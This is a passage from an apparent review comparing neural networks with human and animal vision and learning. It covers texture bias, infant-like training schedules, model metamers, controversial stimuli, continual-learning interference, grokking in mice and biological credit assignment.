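Style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that replaced the background with white and then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount restored. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the transferred textures carry colour and pieces of outline, and that people clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

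The images are also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, people's answers reached 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels instead of a preselected few, they got the shape right for 4% of the images and the texture right for 21%. The shape-bias score doesn't reflect such failures, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

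Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained, which avoided forcing a choice between cues. Shuffling the squares of a 3-by-3 grid disrupts an object's overall shape, shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts its local shape, and smoothing removes texture. They tested twenty people and twelve networks, including CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions.

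| Share of original accuracy that remained | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

A network that relied mainly on texture should perform well on images cut into shuffled squares, but the basic ResNet-50 performed poorly. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet, so part of the drop in performance may come from those edges rather than the loss of shape. Either way, "texture bias" is a poor description of the network, although the network still differs greatly from people.

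The two versions of ResNet-50 share an architecture, so the gap between 27.6% and 61.8% comes from training. The modern version was trained for longer, with stronger regularisation and more varied alterations of the images. Architecture may matter too, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other convolutional designs, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

### Training on an infant's view of the world

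Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, while networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether this difference matters. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and turned them into a schedule for altering training images. The network first trained on blurred, greyish images without faint detail, then on sharper and more colourful ones as its simulated age increased.

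To simulate weak sensitivity to contrast, Lu and colleagues split each image into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and deleted those weaker than a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\, 1)}.$$

Here $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how severe the early restriction is and how fast it lifts. When $C_t$ reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the network receives every pattern.

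With ordinary training on 1.5 million photographs, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 63.0% of new photographs correctly. One version of the schedule raised its shape bias to 0.90, close to the adult human score, but lowered its accuracy somewhat. Another raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. All the test images were sharp. Lu and colleagues picked these versions from a range of settings partly for their shape bias, which makes the near-human score less impressive than it looks. But they chose the settings on a smaller set of photographs, and a balanced version also raised shape bias in eight other architectures without further tuning.

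They then trained networks on parts of the schedule. Blur alone, the main focus of earlier studies, raised shape bias only to 0.41. Limited contrast alone raised it to 0.73, and all three restrictions together raised it to 0.85. Limiting contrast may have this effect because faint patterns mostly carry texture, while strong, coarse ones carry an object's overall structure. A network that received the same restrictions at random times relied less on shape than one that received them in order of age.

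A second test is more persuasive because the cue-conflict score has so many faults. It uses scenes whose parts are arranged to form a larger shape. After training on the schedule, ResNet-50 recognised 36.2% of the hidden shapes, compared with 8.7% after ordinary training. GPT-4o recognised 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%, even when prompted to look for the shape. A network trained on repainted photographs recognised only 14.3%, despite its high shape bias.

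That network may have learned partly to ignore backgrounds. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), training on repainted images raised shape bias about as much as masking out the background texture in the test images did for ordinary networks. Neither change necessarily makes a network better at perceiving whole shapes.

Lu and colleagues kept the architecture and photographs the same, so their results show that the order and quality of training images can change a network's inductive bias. The effect also appeared in networks that learned without labels. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports that restricting colour, sharpness and timing in videos made networks that learned without labels more robust to corrupted images. These findings fit Bosch and colleagues' view that networks' reliance on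 texture reflects the constraints under which they learn.

The resemblance to people comes partly from the schedule itself, which is based on measurements of human vision. But the schedule contains no human judgements about shape and texture, and texture stays useful for the task throughout, unlike in the repainted photographs. It is unclear whether infants acquire their preference for shape in this way. Some children born with cataracts have lasting trouble recognising configurations after the cataracts are removed, and Lu and colleagues suspect this is because they missed part of the normal progression. But these children also missed much ordinary visual experience, which could cause the same trouble.

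### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Cue-conflict images test for a difference that researchers already suspected. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for invariances without having to guess them first. Two stimuli are metamers for a system if they differ physically but produce the same response in it. For people, a suitable mixture of red and green light is a metamer of pure yellow light.

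To make a metamer for one layer of a network, Feather and colleagues recorded the layer's activity $f(x)$ for a photograph $x$. They then took an image $x'$ of random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert},$$

leaving the network's weights unchanged. They kept the result only if the two activity patterns matched far better than those of random pairs of training images, and if the network put $x'$ in the same category as $x$. In a network without feedback, later layers cannot recover a difference that an earlier layer has lost, so the two images also match in every later layer.

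About twenty people in each experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If people share the network's invariances, they should see a cat in an image that the network treats as the same as a photograph of a cat. They usually chose the right category for metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. Metamers from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell to near the chance level of about 6%. This happened with all ten networks in the first two experiments, including some of the best at predicting responses in the visual cortex. Metamers from late layers of two speech-recognition networks also sounded like noise to people.

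Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so labels weren't the cause. Texture bias wasn't the cause either, because metamers from networks trained on repainted photographs were just as hard to recognise. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though they were still harder to recognise than photographs. In this procedure, researchers compute small changes to the training images that mislead the network, and train it to give the right answer anyway. Training with random changes of the same size didn't help.

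Other networks usually failed to recognise late-layer metamers too. Across 219 layers from many vision networks, the layers whose metamers other networks recognised best also tended to be those whose metamers people recognised best. Many of the invariances that people lack are therefore specific to one network. By contrast, ordinary ImageNet training moved all four of Geirhos and colleagues' networks away from human vision in the same direction. The metamer result fits the idea that the networks are imperfect versions of the same thing.

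Individual people might have invariances that nobody else shares. Feather and colleagues couldn't check this because their method of making metamers requires access to a system's connections and responses. A newer method, *MAME*, guides the search for metamers with feedback from human observers. Feather and colleagues argue that such invariances can be avoided, since adversarial training removes some of them from networks. This is true of networks, but how many a human brain has is still unknown.

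The test is also more informative when a network fails than when it passes. A network that simply copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself. But if people can tell a photograph from its metamer and the layer can't, people must be using information that the layer has discarded. Comparing kernels on photographs alone could easily miss this, because the comparison wouldn't include the metamers.

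### Images that two networks read differently

The metamer experiments show that a network differs from people, but they don't directly test which of two networks better predicts human judgements. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, constructed images for that purpose. Suppose network A should see a 7 in an image $x$ and network B a 3. The controversiality score is

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7 \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(3 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(7 \mid x)\,\},$$

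where $p_A(7 \mid x)$ is the probability that A gives to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if each network confidently sees its own digit and rejects the other. If both see a 7 with a probability of 0.95, then $1 - p_B(7 \mid x)$ is 0.05 and the score can be no higher. Golan and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise the score, aiming for at least 0.75. A person can't agree with both networks about the resulting image, so the answer counts against at least one of them.

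In the first experiment, 30 people saw 720 such images, 20 for each pair among nine models, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. They rated how likely each digit was to be present and could reject all the digits. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed, the image was often meaningless to people, although one network confidently classified it as a 7 and the other as a 3.

The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative model, which learns how images of each digit vary and classifies a new image as the digit that would best account for it. A second experiment used seven models and small photographs of objects and animals. The best predictor in that experiment was a hybrid that learned both to classify images and to estimate how probable they were. One of the ordinary classifiers had the same basic architecture but did considerably worse, so architecture can't explain the hybrid's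 advantage. Training may not explain all of it either, because the hybrid also adjusted its early activity in 20 steps before classifying an image.

Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition includes some generative inference. Their evidence is limited to two small tasks, and no model reached even the lower estimate of the noise ceiling, which is how well other people's average ratings predict one person's. On ordinary digits, the generative model predicted people's ratings less well than the ordinary classifiers did, so testing only those digits would have ranked the models differently.

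### Whether strange images are a fair test

Training on photographs doesn't prepare a network for noise-like patterns, so its mistakes on them may reveal little about how it normally processes images. Geirhos and colleagues faced this problem when their networks did poorly on silhouettes and line drawings. The results could mean that the networks made little use of shape, or only that drawings are very unlike photographs. The researchers turned to style transfer because it keeps more of the statistics of natural images.

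Golan and colleagues reply that natural images cannot settle the question. Almost any large network can learn to label new images drawn from the same source as its training images, so accurate networks will mostly agree on them, whatever features they use. For instance, owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could tell pets from wild animals by the traces each type of camera leaves in the image. Its labels would match people's on similar photographs, and might be more accurate than those of a network that used the animals' appearance.

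An inductive bias shows only where the possible generalisations disagree. Training a network on odd images doesn't necessarily remove the differences between its judgements and people's. Golan and colleagues trained one network on images that weren't digits as well as on digits, and it still identified digits in images that people found meaningless.

But ordinary images can also test which rule a network follows, as long as the possible rules classify them differently. A soft green mango is an ordinary fruit, yet it separates the rule about softness from the rule about colour. A network's response to noise may tell us little about how it would classify next year's photographs. The most useful images for testing claims about everyday generalisation are therefore close to natural ones but still separate the possible rules, such as photographs of pets taken with professional cameras. Golan and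 colleagues also recommend searching for natural images on which networks disagree.

The metamer results show that the late layers of these networks do not contain everything people use to recognise objects, and this holds however strange the images look. But the results are weaker evidence that the networks and people would classify a new photograph differently.

### How much of the difference remains

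Some newer training methods produce networks that rely more on shape, as people do. Kim and colleagues made separate, clearly recognisable images of shapes and of textures, and found a consistent preference for shape in two families of models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. OpenCLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 from a very large collection of images without labels. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still relied mostly on texture, while networks also guided by language relied much more on shape. That comparison used images whose textures conflicted with their shapes, so it may share the faults of the original test.

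None of this shows that the gap has closed. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 date from before 2024, and newer general-purpose models have replaced the versions of GPT and Gemini that did poorly on hidden shapes. The metamer and controversial-image results come from still older networks, so they don't show whether the leading models of 2026 fail in the same way.

The claim that convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards texture fails, because changing only the training greatly altered the bias, and the test itself produced part of the original effect. The evidence that ordinary ImageNet classifiers generalise differently from people is much stronger. It comes from both altered photographs and synthetic images, and the methods have different weaknesses.

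A human-like score on one test is poor evidence that a network shares people's inductive bias more generally. Training on repainted photographs brought ResNet-50 most of the way to the human shape bias, but its metamers remained as hard for people to recognise as before, and it was still poor at finding hidden shapes. Networks trained on the infant schedule have passed a more demanding test of shape. Making metamers from one of Lu and colleagues' networks would test whether the schedule also removes invariances that people lack, or mainly changes how the network weighs shape against texture.

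## Experiments on how learning unfolds over time

Lu and colleagues' networks came to rely on shape partly because they saw blurred, faint images first and sharp ones later. Order matters even more when a learner learns two tasks in sequence, because learning the second can destroy knowledge of the first. Psychologists call this retroactive interference in people. In networks the loss can be almost total, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The common view has been that people largely avoid catastrophic forgetting, which would suggest that they learn differently from networks.

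### Learning a second rule and returning to the first

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) challenged this view by giving people and networks the same two tasks. The participants learned where plants grow on an imaginary planet by choosing points on a circle. Each plant had a summer and a winter location, and the rule was a fixed angle from the summer location to the winter one, for example 120° clockwise. Participants learned six plants under rule A, then six new plants under rule B, and then returned to the first six. Nobody told them that a second task was coming.

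On each trial, participants chose the summer location, saw the correct answer, and then chose the winter location. Anyone who knew the rule could work out the winter location from the summer one. When participants returned to the original plants, they got no feedback about winter, so their answers showed which rule they were using.

The 305 participants were in three groups: rule B was the same as rule A for 103 of them, differed by 30° for 101 (the "near" group) and differed by 180° for 101 (the "far" group). Holton and colleagues preregistered their main predictions, and about half the data came from a replication. For each participant, they also trained a linear network with one hidden layer, like those in Saxe and colleagues' theory, on that person's sequence of trials. They repeated the sequence 100 times in each phase because the networks needed more training.

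Transfer is the benefit that earlier learning brings to a new task. Holton and colleagues measured it by how well winter accuracy held up when the new plants appeared. Accuracy ranged from 0 for an answer on the opposite side of the circle to 1 for an exact answer. On this measure of transfer, the same-rule group scored about 0.24 higher than the far group (1.33 standard deviations), and the near group scored about 0.18 higher than the far group (0.93 standard deviations).

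But when members of the near group returned to the original plants, they were more likely than the far group to apply rule B by mistake. The difference in probability was about 0.2, or 0.53 standard deviations, after Holton and colleagues excluded 28 people who had never learned rule B. The pattern was more extreme in the networks. Near networks completely replaced rule A with rule B, while far networks kept rule A intact.

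In the networks, this happens because all the plants share the weights from the hidden layer to the output. Each plant has its own input unit, so training on the new plants doesn't change the weights from the old plants to the hidden layer. But when rule B is close to rule A, the network gives the new plants the same kind of hidden activity as the old ones and slightly adjusts the shared output weights. The old plants' activity then produces rule B answers too.

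The network's output format explains why a 180° change avoids this. Write a plant's summer location as a point $s$ on a circle around the origin, and rule A as a rotation $R_A$. The correct output is then the pair $(s, R_A s)$. For a plant at $s'$ under rule B it is $(s', R_B s')$, and the inner product of the two outputs is

$$s \cdot s' + (R_A s) \cdot (R_B s').$$

If the rules differ by 180°, the second term equals $-s \cdot s'$, so the sum is zero for every pair of plants. The outputs for the two tasks lie in planes at right angles, and the far networks developed hidden representations at right angles as well. The far rules are therefore unrelated for the network rather than opposed, and it learned the second rule slowly. The error stayed level for a while before falling, as Saxe and colleagues' theory predicts when a network has to build up a new mode from small weights. If the rules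 differ by 30°, the planes are only 15° apart, and the near networks used a single plane for both tasks.

Nobody knows whether people represent locations in this format. People might also keep the far rules apart because such a drastic change is easy to notice. The behavioural match is therefore stronger evidence for a shared trade-off between transfer and interference than for a shared geometry.

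### Lumpers and splitters

The near group's average combined two kinds of learner. Holton and colleagues analysed interference in 80 people from this group, of whom 38 mostly applied rule B to the original plants and 42 went back to rule A. The researchers called the first kind lumpers and the second splitters, after Charles Darwin's terms for naturalists who merge species and those who divide them.

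Lumpers coped better with the switch to task B. They were also better at placing one plant whose winter location participants never saw and could only infer from the rule. Splitters were better at remembering individual summer locations, which couldn't be inferred from any rule, so lumpers had not simply tried harder. When asked at the end which half of the experiment a plant had first appeared in, splitters were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for lumpers.

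Holton and colleagues produced both profiles in networks by changing only the size of the initial weights into the hidden layer. Small weights led to rich learning, in which the network built a compact representation around the rule. When the weights were large, the network showed lazy learning, in which each plant kept a strong and largely random pattern of hidden activity that overlapped little with the others. The network can then adjust its answer for one plant without much effect on the rest, but learning about one plant also helps it little with the next.

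| | Lumpers | Rich networks | Splitters | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy when task B began | −0.06 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.43 |
| Winter accuracy for the plant without winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Summer accuracy during task A | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Rich networks always applied rule B to the original plants, while lazy networks did so with a probability of 0.20. Holton and colleagues had used interference to sort people into groups, so the evidence comes from the other measures. Changing one setting in the networks shifted all of these measures in the same direction as in people, though often by a different amount. Networks with three well-known remedies for forgetting, including replay of old examples, matched the splitters less well.

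But a person who memorises plants instead of working out a rule would also behave like a splitter, and "lazy" may just be a new name for that strategy. The size of a network's initial weights has no known counterpart in the brain, and Holton and colleagues recorded no brain activity. They cite a study of mice in which individual differences in interference correlated with how separately the animals' neurons represented what they had learned, which is closer to the evidence needed to support the comparison in humans. It is also unclear whether a lumper in this experiment would be a lumper in another.

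The size of a network's initial weights also affects how much its wiring matters. Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, trained networks with feedback connections on Holton and colleagues' task. Some networks had a separate module for each task, and others had a single pool of units. With large initial weights, the two designs behaved much alike. With small ones, only the modular networks arranged the two tasks by similarity, with overlap for similar rules and separation for dissimilar ones. Researchers who compare the wiring of a network and a brain may therefore miss what matters unless they also know how each one learns.

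### Practice in blocks and mixed practice

In a 2018 experiment by Timo Flesch and colleagues, people and standard networks appeared to learn in opposite ways. People decided which trees to plant in two gardens. The reward depended on how leafy a tree was in the north garden and on how dense its branches were in the south garden. A picture of the garden appeared before each tree. One group practised in one garden and then in the other, while another group switched between gardens at random. Everyone then took a test that mixed the gardens and gave no feedback.

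The people who had practised in blocks did better, although only the other group had practised frequent switching. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, reanalysed the answers and found that mixed practice had led learners to blend the two rules. In either garden, these learners tended to accept trees that were both leafy and branchy. Blending works when the rules agree but causes errors when only one feature is favourable.

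A standard network did the reverse. With mixed training, it learned both rules perfectly, and about 20% of its hidden units came to respond to the relevant feature in only one garden. After training in blocks, it applied the second garden's rule to both gardens. The garden never changes during a block, so the network can do well without using the garden signal.

To make a network learn as people do, Flesch and colleagues added two mechanisms. One is a sluggish task signal, which carries over information from earlier trials. If $c_t$ is 1 in the north garden and 0 in the south garden, the network receives

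$$\tilde{c}_t = (1-\alpha)\,c_t + \alpha\,\tilde{c}_{t-1},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much carries over. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the learner has spent a long time in the north garden. On the first trial in the south garden the signal is still 0.8, but by the tenth it has fallen to about 0.1. In blocks, therefore, the signal is mostly right. When gardens alternate at random it hovers around 0.5, and the network learns a blend of the two rules like the one people learned.

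Sluggishness explains why people learn worse when the tasks are mixed, but not why they don't forget the first task when the tasks come in blocks. To explain that, Flesch and colleagues used context gating, in which the task signal switches some hidden units on and others off. A unit with a positive weight from the north signal and a negative weight from the south signal can stay silent throughout a block in the south garden. A silent unit contributes nothing to the error, so training doesn't change its weights and it keeps what it learned in the north.

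Researchers had previously set such gates by hand. Flesch and colleagues let the network learn them by alternating ordinary training steps with Hebbian ones, which strengthen connections between units that are active together. Because the inputs in this task differ most in which garden they come from, the Hebbian steps gave many hidden units weights of opposite sign from the two garden signals.

With both mechanisms, networks did better after blocked training than after mixed training and made the same kinds of error as people. This shows that the mechanisms are enough to produce the human pattern. It is weaker evidence that brains use them, because Flesch and colleagues chose them to explain a result they already knew and took the idea of gating from research on the prefrontal cortex. The networks also needed a careful balance between the two kinds of training step, and they forgot more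 as the blocks got longer.

Brain scans give the gating account some support. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) describes scans of people who had learned the tree task in blocks. In parietal and frontal areas, activity reflected mainly the relevant feature in each garden, and activity for the two gardens lay in planes at right angles, as in a network after rich learning. Early visual cortex represented both features in both gardens, as a lazy network does. A brain may therefore be rich in some areas and lazy in others, which would make it hard to classify a whole person as either.

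### Whether the results conflict

Holton and colleagues found that people and networks forget in similar ways, whereas in the tree experiment, training in blocks helped people and ruined a standard network's performance. These results are compatible because Holton and colleagues trained everyone in blocks, so their experiment provides no evidence about mixed practice. Also, although people in the tree experiment did better after blocked training than after mixed training, they may still have forgotten some of what they learned.

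Leafiness and branchiness are unrelated rules, yet the standard network lost the first one, while Holton and colleagues' far networks kept theirs. The difference probably comes from the input. The same trees appeared in both gardens, so the tree network had to use the same input weights for both rules, with only the garden signal to tell them apart. Holton and colleagues used new plants for the second task and gave each its own input unit, which made the two tasks much easier to separate. How much a network forgets depends on what the two tasks share, so it is too coarse to say that networks forget and people remember.

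A third experiment found that similarity between tasks can slow learning from the start. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) had 54 people alternate between predicting whether two kinds of seed would grow. Growth depended on the amounts of water and light for one kind and on the seed's position on a map for the other. During training, people whose two tasks had the same structure were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for people whose tasks had different structures. The researchers had expected the opposite. The gap shrank with practice and was no longer statistically significant in the final test.

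They also recorded the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. In the same-structure group, the patterns for the two tasks were positively correlated during training but negatively correlated in the test. People seem to have begun with overlapping representations and then separated them.

Menghi and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Holton and colleagues' because their tasks alternated instead of coming in blocks. That is plausible, since an existing representation helps a learner who needs only the new rule, but overlap hinders one who needs both rules at once. But the two experiments also used different tasks, and neither compared blocked with alternating tasks. Menghi and colleagues' network learned same-structure tasks more slowly when the two tasks' inputs partly overlapped, equally fast when they didn't overlap, and much faster when they were identical. This doesn't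 settle the question either, because the network matches people only if one assumes the right amount of overlap, which nobody has measured independently.

### Complementary learning systems

All these experiments were short. Holton and colleagues' participants took 35 minutes on average, but people retain skills for decades. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, they can do so because the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores new experiences quickly, while the neocortex learns slowly. The hippocampus later replays stored experiences, mixing old tasks with new ones, so that connection strengths in the neocortex can gradually change to suit both. In effect, replay turns training in blocks into mixed training, which a standard network needs. Researchers have observed rapid replay in rodents and humans.

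The designers of the first deep networks that learned to play Atari games used this idea by storing past moments of play and feeding them back to the networks during training. Replay may reduce forgetting in both these networks and the brain, but because the designers borrowed the idea, the similarity is not evidence of convergence.

The theory also seems to conflict with the tree experiment, where mixing the tasks made people perform worse. But Flesch and colleagues list cases where varied practice helps people, including sports, foreign languages, mathematical concepts and recognising painters' styles. Perhaps people first need a block of practice to separate two tasks, and only then benefit from mixing them, whether in practice or in replay. Replay and other slow processes might also reduce the interference present soon after learning. Retesting Holton and colleagues' lumpers after a night's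 sleep would show whether their resemblance to rich networks lasts.

### Grokking and overtraining in mice

Training can keep changing a network after its score on the training examples has stopped improving. In 2022 Power and colleagues described networks that fitted their training examples early but did badly on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, their accuracy on new ones rose abruptly, an effect the researchers called grokking.

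Researchers have proposed several causes, including a penalty on large weights and competition between parts of the network that memorise and parts that generalise. In one recent account that connects these causes, the network first fits the examples through lazy learning, and then, late in training, rich learning gives it features that suit the task. In classification, this often increases the margin, the distance between the boundary separating two classes and the examples closest to it. A boundary that barely includes the firmest sweet mango a learner has tasted will misclassify a sweet one that is slightly firmer. Moving the boundary away from all the known examples doesn't change how they are classified, but it may correct the answer about the new one.

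*Do Mice Grok?* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) looked for something similar in the brain by reanalysing recordings from *Experience-dependent evolution of odor mixture representations in piriform cortex* (Berners-Lee, Shtrahman and colleagues, 2023). Four mice had learned to distinguish one target mixture of three odours from hundreds of mixtures of other odours, licking left or right to show their choice. They stopped improving after about eight days, at around 90% correct. Training continued for another 18 days, while electrodes recorded neurons in the posterior piriform cortex, an area that processes smells.

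Although the mice's performance stayed level, a decoder that predicted from the neurons whether a mouse had smelled the target became more accurate over this period. Kumar and colleagues also found that activity for target and non-target odours generally grew more distinct, and that the margin increased. For each day $t$, they defined the margin as

$$M(t) = \frac{1}{\lVert w(t) \rVert},$$

where $w(t)$ is the smallest set of readout weights for which $y_i\, w \cdot \phi_t(x_i) \geq 1$ on every trial $i$. Here $\phi_t(x_i)$ is the neurons' activity on that trial, and $y_i$ is 1 for the target and −1 for other odours. Fitting the best boundary afresh each day matters because the margin can then grow only if the neural code itself changes, not because a readout has had longer to learn from a fixed code.

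The mice later met harder mixtures that contained one of the target's three odours. Mice with more overtraining tended to do better on these. Berners-Lee and colleagues also found that performance was better when neurons were more robustly selective for the target.

To see whether training on the easy mixtures could be enough, Kumar and colleagues built a small network with one trainable hidden layer. It received each odour mixture through fixed random connections, loosely like those that carry odour signals to the piriform cortex, and learned to separate one target from 200 other mixtures. After about 1,000 passes through the data, its training error had levelled off, but it still confused the target with 20 hard mixtures it had never trained on. Over the next 8,000 passes, the margin between the target and the other mixtures grew, and accuracy on the hard mixtures rose abruptly. Mixtures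 that shared more with the target took longer to learn.

The network can keep learning after it reaches perfect performance because its error measure also penalises correct answers that are uncertain, so these answers still change the weights. Kumar and colleagues speculate that uncertainty, the energy used by neural activity or the mice's occasional mistakes could drive this continued learning in the brain.

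They also use the idea to explain a disputed finding from animal psychology, that overtrained animals adapt faster when the experimenter swaps the right and wrong answers. If a readout learns targets $y$ from a fixed code with kernel $K$, its error after time $t$ is

$$y^{T} e^{-2Kt}\, y,$$

which stays the same when $-y$ replaces $y$. Features that suit a task therefore suit its reversal equally well, and overtraining should improve both. But the simulation compared a trained network with an untrained one. The psychological effect is a difference between animals that have just mastered a task and animals that have practised it for longer, which this comparison doesn't test.

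### Limits of the mouse recordings

The mouse data cannot show whether grokking, a late and abrupt improvement on new examples, took place. The hard mixtures appeared only towards the end, so nobody knows how well the mice would have classified them when they first mastered the task. The mice also received water for classifying these mixtures correctly, so unlike the network, they could learn from them directly. Berners-Lee and colleagues made no recordings during the first days of learning, so the data also cannot show whether learning in the piriform cortex started lazy and became rich.

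The electrodes picked up about 15 neurons a day, not necessarily the same ones, so a larger margin on a later day could partly reflect a more informative sample. Kumar and colleagues measured the margin as the average distance from the boundary to the nearest 1% of trials, or about two trials out of 200, and checked the result using the nearest 5%. In one mouse, the separation between target and other odours got slightly worse. For another, they left out the last few days, when the decoder fell far below chance although the mouse still performed well.

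*Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex* points out that odour representations in piriform cortex also drift over days. Random drift would be unlikely to separate the target from other odours in most of the mice, but with four animals, drift makes a trend harder to trust. Kumar and colleagues also counted spikes in the half-second after the odour ended, when a mouse could have been licking. Since the two choices required licks in different directions, some of the measured separation may reflect movement instead of smell, although this alone wouldn't explain why the separation grew.

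In the original study, neurons also became more selective for certain non-target mixtures that the mice smelled repeatedly but never had to tell apart from other non-targets. Familiarity explains this change, whereas increasing the margin between target and non-target does not. Because the target was the most familiar mixture, familiarity might also explain part of its growing separation from the non-targets.

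Kumar and colleagues call their findings suggestive and propose a more direct experiment. Researchers would use several target mixtures, record hundreds of neurons, and include a few hard mixtures of graded difficulty from the first day of training. If mice grok, their accuracy on the hard mixtures should stay low after they master the ordinary ones and rise later, as the neural classes separate. A control group of mice that smelled the same mixtures equally often without having to classify them would show how much of the separation comes from familiarity.

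## Physiological evidence on learning rules

In the odour experiment, the mice's neural code changed with practice, but the recordings could not show how their synapses changed in a useful direction. Any learner with several layers of connections has to work out which connections to change, and how, to reduce an error. This problem is called credit assignment, and artificial networks usually solve it by backpropagation. Finding out whether brains do anything similar requires studying synapses and the signals that reach them.

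### One step of backpropagation

*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but still expect the smell.

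A small network can represent this with one input unit $x$ for the sight of the river, one hidden unit $h$ and two outputs:

$$h = wx, \qquad y_1 = ah, \qquad y_2 = bh.$$

Here $y_1$ predicts the sound and $y_2$ the smell. If $x$ and all three weights equal 1, both predictions are 1. The correct values are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell, so the errors are $e_1 = 1$ and $e_2 = 0$. Backpropagation changes the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the loss, which is half the sum of the squared errors.

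For an output weight, the gradient is the output's error times the hidden unit's activity, as in the delta rule. This gives 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. The hidden unit has no correct value of its own, so backpropagation sends the output errors back through the output weights:

$$e_h = a e_1 + b e_2 = 1.$$

Multiplying $e_h$ by the input gives a gradient of 1 for $w$. With a step size of 0.2, $a$ and $w$ fall to 0.8 and $b$ stays at 1. The next time the bear sees the river, the network's prediction for the sound improves to 0.64, but its prediction for the smell, which was previously correct, falls to 0.8. More steps will correct the smell prediction. In a deeper network, the same calculation passes errors back from each layer to the one before.

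### Backward weights and separate phases

A computer program can use the same weight $a$ to pass activity forwards and errors backwards. A synapse transmits signals in one direction, so a brain would need separate backward connections whose strengths kept matching those of the forward ones as they changed.

Backpropagation also needs two separate phases, one in which the network computes its activity and another in which it holds that activity fixed while errors travel back. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) notes that a brain would have to store the activity from the first phase until the second. In living brains, learning signals also strongly affect neural activity, whereas backpropagation assumes they do not.

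A network can learn even if its forward and backward weights don't match at the start. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues described feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights. In the bear's network, the hidden unit's error would become $c_1e_1 + c_2e_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ never change. These errors may not help much at first, but they affect the hidden units' activity. The output weights change in proportion to that activity, so the forward weights gradually become more like the backward ones, which makes the errors more useful. Feedback alignment works well on small tasks, but in later tests it did much worse than backpropagation on large collections of images.

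Feedback alignment predicts that during learning, forward connections will become more like the backward ones, which stay the same. In the model that Song and colleagues favour, both change by equal amounts, and any initial mismatch can fade if synapses decay. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring both sets of connections in the same animals throughout learning. The most relevant recent experiments instead recorded the signals that reach individual neurons.

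### Teaching signals in dendrites

Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, receive most of their forward input near the cell body. Feedback from other areas arrives mainly at the apical dendrites, branches that extend towards the surface of the brain. Several theories propose that these dendrites receive the teaching signal while the cell body continues to process forward input, so the two processes would not need separate phases. If so, the dendrites of neurons that help with a task should receive the opposite signal from those of neurons that hinder it, whereas a single signal broadcast to every neuron would affect both groups alike.

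Testing this requires knowing which neurons help, so in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) decided that themselves. They connected eight or ten neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of the neurons, chosen at random, turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water. Six mice learned the task over 14 days, mostly by reducing activity in the neurons that turned the pattern away.

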